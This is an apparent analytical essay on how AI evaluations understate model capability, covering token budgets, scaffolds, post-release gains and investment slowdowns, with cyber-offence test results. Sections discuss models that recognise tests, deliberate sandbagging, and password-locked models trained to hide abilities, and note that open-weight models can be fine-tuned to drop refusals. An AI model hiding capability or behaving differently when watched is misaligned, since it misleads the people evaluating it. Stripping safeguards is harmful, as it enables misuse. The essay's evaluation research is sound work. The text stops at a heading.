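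When a test limits the tokens a model can use, the longest tasks are the first to become impossible to finish. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise nearly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a task twice as long requires between 1.6 and 2 times as many. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million, every model would have failed, including any that could finish with a larger budget.

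More computing time doesn't help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with far more tokens than testers normally allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
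| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The margins of error on the two large gains are almost as wide as the gains, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. But on HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing time helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. If so, low-budget tests are likely to understate hacking ability much more than medical knowledge.

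It may also be getting harder to know how much computing time to give a model in a test. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 stopped improving once they had used about as much computing time on a problem as they had used per problem in training. Some newer models seem to keep improving well past that point. If a model was trained using up to 100,000 tokens per problem and still does better with a million, a tester has no obvious point at which to cap its computing time. People outside the company usually don't know how much computing time the model used per problem in training, so they can't tell which kind of model they have.

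### Too few attempts

A model that solves a task on one attempt in twenty will fail five attempts in a row about 77% of the time. Testers who run each task five times would usually miss an ability that a persistent attacker could use.

McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit up to 999 answers within a single attempt. This raised scores by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with the first answer alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 25 points when the software told them whether each answer was right and 9 when it didn't. Someone breaking into a computer system gets this kind of feedback automatically, but someone asking for medical advice does not.

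However, the scoring was generous. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Scores fell on most of the benchmarks when only the first or only the last answer counted. Some of the measured gain would therefore be useless to a person who couldn't tell which answer was right.

### Refusals and awareness of a test

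Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a test that counts only completed tasks treats those refusals as failures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who counted refusals as failures could credit Astra with completing at most 8.5% of these requests and Sol with up to 41%, even though Astra is much better at hacking. The low score would be a fair measure of what the public version will do, but a government could not use it to judge what a thief could do with a stolen copy after removing the safeguards.

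AISI gets round this problem by testing versions with the safeguards switched off. It is harder to correct for models that recognise a test and behave differently, perhaps more cautiously than in ordinary use. In principle, a model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To measure the effect, testers would need to compare the model's behaviour with how it acts when it doesn't detect a test, and they can't be sure when that is.

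### Experiments in which the true ability is known

With an ordinary model, testers never learn how much ability they missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained models with about seven billion parameters to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score without the password corresponds to M, and the score with it shows what the model could do. The researchers could therefore measure how much of the difference each elicitation method recovered without the password.

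The researchers tested programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of mistakes in code. Their main method was fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples. For tasks that called for long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Examples from one subject often restored the model's ability in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

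The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from a weaker model, performance usually stayed well below the true level, however many were used. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and is rewarded for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

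In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities in a way that is harder to undo than an ordinary password lock. Better prompts still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. An outside tester who could prompt a company's model but not fine-tune it would have reported that the programming ability was missing.

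These experiments show that large elicitation gaps are possible and that testers can often close them. They don't show how often such gaps occur naturally, because the researchers hid the abilities on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password is a simple rule, whereas real models may hide abilities in more complicated ways. They are also wary of relying on fine-tuning once models surpass the people who write the examples. This is less of a problem when testing for hacking, because testers can reward a successful break-in without knowing how to do it themselves. It is harder to do the same in biology, where a laboratory procedure may take weeks to check.

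### Tests that run out of difficulty

A test can also hide ability by being too easy. In May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest self-contained hacking tasks, even with a small budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI could no longer tell how much longer the tasks could get before the models began to fail.

AISI had meanwhile been building harder simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike The Last Ones, it had strong defences and no deliberate route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke in without human help on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

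*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

The result also has weaknesses that make the models look more capable. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had found that the model could attack a range of real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI used different targets, so both results can be right, but it is unclear whether AISI got more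 out of the model or gave it an easier network.

### Models that the public cannot test

Outsiders can't measure a model until its developer gives them access. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI had rated its earlier models one level lower.

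Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that the model came out on 3 September. For those 27 days, the public knew of the possible danger only because OpenAI had announced it. Anyone judging the company's progress by GPT-5.6 Sol would have been relying on a model that later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while its successor succeeded every time.

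Early access for a government tester narrows this gap for officials, but the public may still have to wait. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, about two weeks after the model's release. A slump in AI investment could lengthen such delays if a company short of money kept an expensive model for its own staff, or shorten them if the company rushed the model out to earn revenue.

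### Could any result prove the premise wrong?

The claim that tests understate what models can do is untestable if its believers can always blame a low score on the testers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher and investor, argued in 2024 that models were "hobbled" and that fairly simple changes would release much greater abilities. Critics fear that after an AI bust, people who had forecast rapid progress would use this idea to argue that the models had been on course all along and somebody had held them back.

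The objection is sound against claims that specify no method or number. No result could disprove "This model is better than it looks," whereas "This model will complete at least 45 of these 100 tasks, with this scaffold and 50 million tokens per attempt" could be disproved within a week. METR's test of adequate elicitation is also falsifiable, because it requires an improvement that another team could predict and then produce.

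Evaluators can also check whether a score is still rising when the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget, y(B), with the score at half of it, y(B/2), and convert the difference into points per tenfold increase in tokens:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

They count a g below one point as weak remaining growth. A score that rises from 40% to 43% when the budget doubles gives a g of about 10, so the test has probably stopped too early. A rise from 40% to 40.2% gives a g of about 0.7, so a larger budget is unlikely to help much unless the testers change something else. On AISI's self-contained hacking tasks, all ten models still had a g above one point at 50 million tokens.

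Some of the results went against the premise. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test, had levelled off within the usual budget. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress well before it ran out of tokens, which suggests that it had reached the limit of its ability. The evidence for a large elicitation gap is therefore strong for recent models in hacking, mixed for mathematics and software, and close to nil for HealthBench.

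Other claims are still guesses. Nobody can prove that a model lacks an ability, since there may always be a prompt that nobody has tried, and a plateau in scores shows only the limits of the methods testers used. Claims about deliberate underperformance, or about unreleased models that no outsider has seen, are even harder to check. Aschenbrenner's argument was largely about future improvements, so it is a forecast of L. An elicitation gap found today only weakly supports that forecast, because E doesn't indicate which methods people will invent.

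Failed attempts to elicit a dangerous ability should make people think the model is less likely to have it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that better elicitation would enable a model to carry out a certain attack. An independent team spends a month trying, with a method that would find the ability 80% of the time if it existed, and fails. The official's estimate should fall to about 17%. Someone who still puts it at 50% would need to explain what the team missed and how another team could find it.

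## How models gain capability after release

Even a flawless test on release day would go out of date, because people keep finding ways to make a finished model more capable. They don't need a new large training run, so such progress could continue after investors had stopped paying for bigger models.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains. The models it covered are long out of date, but most of the methods are still in use.

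### How the methods work

The easiest method is to change the prompt. A user can put a few solved examples before the question to give the model a pattern to follow, or tell it to work through the problem in writing before it answers. The model reads its earlier steps as it writes the next one, so it can build on intermediate results. Reasoning models now write out these steps without being told to.

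To give a model a tool, an engineer describes in the prompt what the tool does and how to call it. When the model writes a call, such as a multiplication problem for a calculator, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's context, and the model continues from there. A model that is bad at long multiplication can then use the calculator instead of working out the answer itself.

Search takes advantage of the variation in a model's answers. The scaffold collects a hundred solutions, a checker scores them, and the scaffold submits the highest-scoring one. The checker may be a program that runs the code or a second model trained to spot mistakes. Without a checker, the scaffold can submit the most common answer. This usually works if the model gets a problem right 40% of the time and its errors are scattered over many wrong answers. But if one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time,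 the scaffold will usually submit that answer, and more attempts make this more likely.

In a team of agents, one copy of the model typically splits the job among other copies, which work at the same time and report back. Some copies may only criticise the others' work. A team can try many approaches at once, but the copies tend to share blind spots.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The training examples often come from letting a model attempt a task many times and keeping the attempts that pass a check. Fine-tuning a model requires its files or a fine-tuning service from its developer.

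### Measuring gains in training compute

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a trivia quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. To compare them, Davidson and colleagues used the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*.
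2. Measure the score *p*\* of such a model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test and a web browser raises its score to 52%. If each doubling of training compute adds 5 points on this test, a model without the browser would need 12/5 = 2.4 doublings to reach 52%. The browser's compute-equivalent gain is therefore 2^2.4, or about 5.3 times the training compute.

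The result depends heavily on how much extra training helps. The same browser would have a gain of 2.3 if each doubling of training compute added 10 points, and 16 if each doubling added 3. A technique can therefore have a very large compute-equivalent gain simply because extra training does little for the task.

Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers had fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning therefore improved results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

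| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
| A checker choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 |
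| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1 |
| InstructGPT, trained to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training compute and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. They didn't count the cost of people's time.

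Davidson and colleagues took scores from other researchers' papers rather than running their own experiments. Those scores often allowed them to calculate only a minimum gain, and they have little confidence in any single figure. Researchers also tend to publish the techniques that work. The survey is decent evidence that cheap methods once produced large gains on particular tests, but not that they made models five or twenty times better overall.

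METR (2024) measured gains directly, on agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, the training done after the main run, raised success on a set of fairly easy agent tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then tried better prompts, better tools and extra computing time, and gained less. Post-training was therefore the most effective method for these models. Outsiders could not freely apply it to GPT-4, although they can apply it to an open-weight model.

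### One model, several scaffolds

The best data on scaffolding come from software repair. The benchmark SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report and the code of the project it came from, then runs tests to check whether the agent's fix works.

*ReCreate* (2026) compares five open-source agents, all running GPT-4o, on 300 of these problems. The best agent solved 147, and the other four solved between 102 and 119. Only 52 problems were solved by all five agents, but 184 were solved by at least one. Someone who ran all five and could recognise a correct fix would therefore have solved 61% of the problems, compared with 49% for the best agent alone.

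*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranging from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. Anthropic released two versions of that model in 2024, so if the range includes both, part of the difference comes from the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a similar effect for Grok 4, which scored 14 to 16 points higher with a scaffold from its developer, xAI, than with the public SWE-agent. Different teams built these scaffolds on different budgets, so it is unclear from the scores which parts of a scaffold helped.

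They also don't show how much of the difference is post-release gain and how much is elicitation gap, because that depends on which scaffolds already existed when each model came out.

### Stronger models seem to need less help

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* gives a range of only 73.2% to 77.6% across scaffolds for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The limited room for improvement at high scores only partly explains why this range is narrower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Moving from the worst scaffold to the best eliminated 30% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures but only 16% of the Opus models'. Even the 16% may overstate the effect of scaffolding, since the Opus range covers two different models.

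METR (2026) compared its own fairly simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Neither product gave a longer time horizon, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work on the software that runs AI models, also found no gain from these products with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded on 75.5% of runs in a minimal scaffold, compared with 73.6% for Sol in Codex and 69.8% for Opus in Claude Code. The benchmark has only 53 tasks, each run three times, so Sol's difference is three runs out of 159.

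*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks under three scaffolds and found that the choice of scaffold mainly affected cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. An attacker with a fixed budget would therefore get twice as many successes with the first scaffold as with the second.

Developers now train models to plan, use tools and check their own work, which probably explains why scaffolds that make them do these things add little. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues note that scaffolds have become much more complex since Davidson and colleagues' survey. But the added complexity doesn't seem to help much, since *From Question Answering to Task Completion* finds that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen tools can do nearly as well as an elaborate one.

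*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides the best evidence against the trend. GAIA tests general assistants with questions, many of which require looking things up and combining the results. Starace ran five recent models in three scaffolds, with the tasks and conditions fixed in advance, and the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by as much as 28 points. This compares a good scaffold with a bad one, so it may show that a bad scaffold can hold back a strong model, not that a clever scaffold can beat a plain one by 28 points.

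*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also found large differences between scaffolds on a simulated customer-service test. The largest was 27 points for GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models, but each scaffold was tested on only 15 tasks, so the gap is four tasks.

The evidence that scaffolding matters less is good for coding but weak elsewhere. AISI found that recent models gained more from large token budgets than older ones did, so people who want more from a recent model may do better to run it for longer, or to run many copies, than to redesign the software around it.

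### The Navier–Stokes agents

OpenAI took this approach to an extreme in September 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up". In the proof, a fluid starts at rest under a smooth force, and its speed grows without limit within a finite time.

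OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into a language that a computer can check.

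Much of the result was due to the model itself. It was an unreleased system, well ahead of GPT-6 Astra and still in training, and OpenAI switched to a newer version of it during the project. The result is therefore not a case of one unchanged model gaining capability after release. OpenAI's account doesn't include results for the new model working alone or for an older model in the same team, so nobody can say exactly how much the model contributed.

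The computing budget is easier to estimate. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, an average of 13 million each, and about 300 billion on all the problems they tried. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, of which Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million. The internal model may have cost much more or less to run, but OpenAI executives also spoke of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If all 10,000 agents worked for the whole run, a single agent would have needed a century to do the same work.

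People contributed ideas as well as money. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach behind the proof. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, alleges that OpenAI adopted their method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI denies seeing their work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

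METR (2026) proposes a measure, the expenditure horizon, that would make results like this easier to interpret. Testers would give agents increasing amounts of money to spend on computing time and estimate how much progress humans would make if paid the same amount. The horizon is the sum at which agents and humans make equal progress. If it were $1,000 for a certain type of break-in, an attacker with $1,000 would do equally well by hiring a person or running agents.

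### The RSA records

RSA encryption is secure because splitting a large number into its two prime factors is very hard. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. The largest that anyone had publicly factored before September 2026 was RSA-250, a 250-digit number that took tens of thousands of computers several months in 2020, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*.

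Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, factored the 260-digit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026 with help from the company's coding agent, Devin. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's report on the Czech site Root.cz, explains that Lu used a known algorithm and existing open-source software. The agents helped rewrite the slowest parts for GPUs (the chips that also run AI models), adjust the settings and organise the computation. The factorisation took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu values at about $414,000.

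Lu estimates that this work made sieving, the longest stage, about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method. Sieving accounted for 77% of the GPU time, so with that method the whole calculation would have cost roughly $3.3 million. The saving came from engineering, not new mathematics. Lu had been searching for factors of very large numbers since at least 2019, so it is unclear how much of the saving he would have achieved without the agents.

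Sixteen days later, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced that he had factored an even larger number with Claude. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that Stephen Weis works at Anthropic and ran the calculation on idle GPUs. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Claude again adapted existing software and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is a little over twice the GPU time of Lu's calculation.

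Neither record threatens the 2048-bit keys in common use, because the difficulty of factoring rises steeply with the size of the number. But in November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor older 1024-bit keys and cut the cost of forging signatures made with them, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

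The RSA records are a better guide than the Navier–Stokes proof to what might happen in a slump. OpenAI needed a new frontier model and millions of dollars of computing time for its proof. For RSA-260, a skilled engineer used a coding agent to make an old attack cheaper, and the computing cost less than 1% of Davidson and colleagues' estimate for training GPT-4.

### Why a slump would not stop this

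Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and all of them depend on investors or on the profits of a larger business. Far more people can improve an existing model, including academics, hobbyists, small firms and criminals. A fall in AI shares would remove few of their reasons for doing so. A slump might even help them if it left more GPUs idle.

Compute-equivalent gain roughly measures how much lost growth in training compute their work could replace. Suppose training compute for the best models had been tripling every year and then stopped growing. A new technique with a gain of 5 would replace about a year and a half of the lost growth on the tasks it helped with. More efficient training methods could replace some of the rest, but only if somebody was still paying for new training runs.

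But a slump would remove some gains. Developers would probably cut additional training of existing models, the most effective method in METR's 2024 experiments. Outsiders might also lose access to a closed model if its developer went bankrupt or stopped running it to save money.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. Once other people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do none of this to their copies. These users can fine-tune the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and add new scaffolds as they come out. If the developer closed down, its staff would no longer be there to warn about new misuse, but the copies would work as well as before.

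The danger from an open-weight model depends on methods that may not exist when its developer decides to release it. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protections starting below the level of capability considered hazardous. If a model is considered hazardous when it succeeds in 40 of 100 attempted intrusions, and its developer expects later methods to add 15 successes, protections should start at 25. An error in that forecast matters much more for an open-weight model, because the developer can't add protections to copies that other people already have.

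Defenders can use the same models. If companies use a new open-weight model to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals exploit them, later improvements to the model will do less harm. But companies might stop doing this during a slump if they decide AI is no longer worth paying for.

### Where the gains run out

Fine-tuning can produce very narrow gains. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested models trained to repair software inside the SWE-agent scaffold. Inside the scaffold, these models beat the original model at a different task, writing a missing function in a large project. Without the scaffold, even the larger fine-tuned model did no better than the original. The scaffold also lowered the larger model's score, from 66.6 without it to 39.6 with a limit of ten steps and 63.5 with a limit of 75.

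The gains from different techniques also overlap. Two techniques with compute-equivalent gains of 5 and 10 would have a combined gain of 50 only if they corrected different mistakes. Using a calculator and voting among many attempts both eliminate arithmetic errors, so a model with one benefits less from the other. Davidson and colleagues expected people to keep finding and combining enhancements, but left open how much improvement the combinations could provide. The small differences between scaffolds for recent coding models suggest that one source of gains may already be shrinking.

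There is less direct evidence about dangerous tasks. Most of the scaffolding comparisons involve repairing software or answering questions, and none measures hacking. Hacking is similar enough to other work with code that many of the same methods should help. Search should help less in biology, where checking a single attempt can take weeks. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment that connected a model to robotic equipment for making chemicals. Such equipment could shorten the wait, though a group trying to make a weapon would still have to obtain the equipment and materials.

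## What happens to AI progress when investment falls

Improving an existing model is cheap, but training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) notes that AI companies pay most of that cost with outside investment, not revenue. Whether capability would keep rising through a long slump therefore depends on how much past progress came from better methods rather than more spending.

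### Computing power times efficiency

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so its yearly growth factor is the product of their growth factors. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold.

If developers froze compute while efficiency kept tripling each year, effective compute would still triple each year. It would take ln 12 / ln 3, or about 2.3 years, to grow twelvefold. In general, if compute had been growing by a factor of *c* each year and efficiency by a factor of *a*, progress that used to take one year would take 1 + ln *c* / ln *a* years after the freeze.

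Current estimates of compute growth are higher than fourfold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Estimates of efficiency growth vary far more. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6-fold with data and model size held fixed. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls, which is easier than advancing the frontier.

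| Yearly growth in efficiency | Effective compute if compute grows fivefold | Years of frozen compute to match one former year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 8-fold | 4.4 |
| 3-fold (the example above) | 15-fold | 2.5 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 50-fold | 1.7 |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 300-fold | 1.4 |

A freeze in spending would slow AI progress less than a freeze in compute, because chips keep getting better. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. A developer with a flat training budget could therefore increase its compute by about half every year, provided chipmakers could afford to keep improving their products.

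Compute growth may slow even without a slump. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which longer runs would no longer make economic sense. Developers could then make up for the lost growth only by using more chips at once.

### Does efficiency improve without more compute?

The frozen-compute example assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same pace, which the best-known historical estimate can't confirm. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, and about 22,000-fold over the period. But the models' developers were also using more compute every year, so the data don't show what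 would have happened if compute had stayed flat.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the inventions of the period to try to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. Most improved efficiency less than twofold, and together those they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. The big exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older type of network called the LSTM.

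The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It was 6.3 times as efficient when trained with 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. Anyone who attributed all progress beyond the growth in compute to better methods would have recorded a fourfold gain in efficiency between those two scales, even though the methods had not changed.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to about 10²² training operations, which was on trend for a notable model in 2023, and could account for an algorithmic gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scales. At 10¹⁶ training operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold. They conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

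This is the most direct evidence against the premise that capability would keep rising, but the experiments were tiny. Ho points out that the result depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models, and the figures for better training data came from other research.

Ho suspects that better data explains much of the gain in efficiency. He observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does. This supports the premise that capabilities could keep growing when investment falls. But OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on good data, so a slump could slow this kind of progress too.

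Research also needs computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. A developer short of chips could protect its next big run by experimenting less, but would then have fewer new methods to use in it. Small experiments can't fully replace large ones, because many methods that work at small scale fail at large scale.

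Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the efficiency of the methods and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 200 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute.

They also give a reason to doubt that the reality would be so harsh. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount, as university laboratories already do. Nobody has yet seen the leading companies try this for several years, so the size of the effect is unknown.

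### Five versions of the freeze

How fast efficiency would keep improving also depends on the returns to research. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and efficiency have both been tripling each year, which implies that efficiency rises in proportion to all the research done so far. With effort tripling every year, all past research amounts to only about 11 months of work at today's pace. If effort stopped growing, another year of research would multiply efficiency by 2.1 instead of tripling it, and each later year would add a smaller percentage.

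AI itself could offset some of this by helping with the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for progress to speed up without any growth in compute or human labour, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (which merges many benchmarks into one scale) would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual effect since early 2025 at about 9%, which they say is probably too high because it relies on Anthropic engineers' own impressions of their speed. They also think the effect has been growing. If it reached 15%, a freeze in compute would matter much less.

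The table applies these assumptions to the original example, in which effective compute had been growing twelvefold a year.

| Assumption | Growth after one year | Growth after three years | Time to grow 12-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 12-fold | 1,728-fold | 1 year |
| Compute frozen, efficiency keeps tripling | 3-fold | 27-fold | 2.3 years |
| Compute and human effort frozen, AI helps at the 9% rate | 2.5-fold | 8-fold | 4 years |
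| Compute and human effort frozen, no growing help from AI | 2.1-fold | 4.3-fold | 10 years |
| Compute frozen, new methods useless without more of it | None | None | Never |

The simple estimate of 2.3 years is therefore optimistic unless AI's contribution to research keeps growing. The middle rows are more plausible for a long freeze, but they depend heavily on a calibration that its creators describe as very rough.

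### A forecast with slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats the time horizon as a function of effective compute and assumes that the compute available for experiments determines how fast efficiency improves. Under this assumption, the long-run growth rate of efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If compute growth fell by half, for example from fourfold to twofold a year, the growth rate of the time horizon would also halve, and a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months.

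The assumption rules out AI systems speeding up their own development without more compute. It also ignores human researchers, but when they are included, halving compute growth still cuts the growth rate of the time horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open-weight models. Within each family, the developers had used nearly the same methods with different amounts of compute. The relationship between compute and time horizon was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales and similar in both families, though it levelled off a little at the top. Two families are not much evidence, and the comparison doesn't measure how fast researchers find new methods.

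The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The first model with a one-month time horizon then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At a success rate of 80%, the same milestone comes seven years later than the old trend implied. If the levelling off in the test data is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at a 50% success rate would come seven years late instead of two.

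The forecast's dates are already somewhat outdated, because time horizons have recently grown faster than the trend it was based on. Spending had not slowed by November 2026 either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

A slowdown can only delay milestones that developers haven't yet reached, so it most delays AI that can do long tasks very reliably. Businesses often need that reliability, but a hacker who can keep trying does not. A slowdown could therefore set back commercial uses of AI by years and some criminal uses by much less.

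### What would soften a crash

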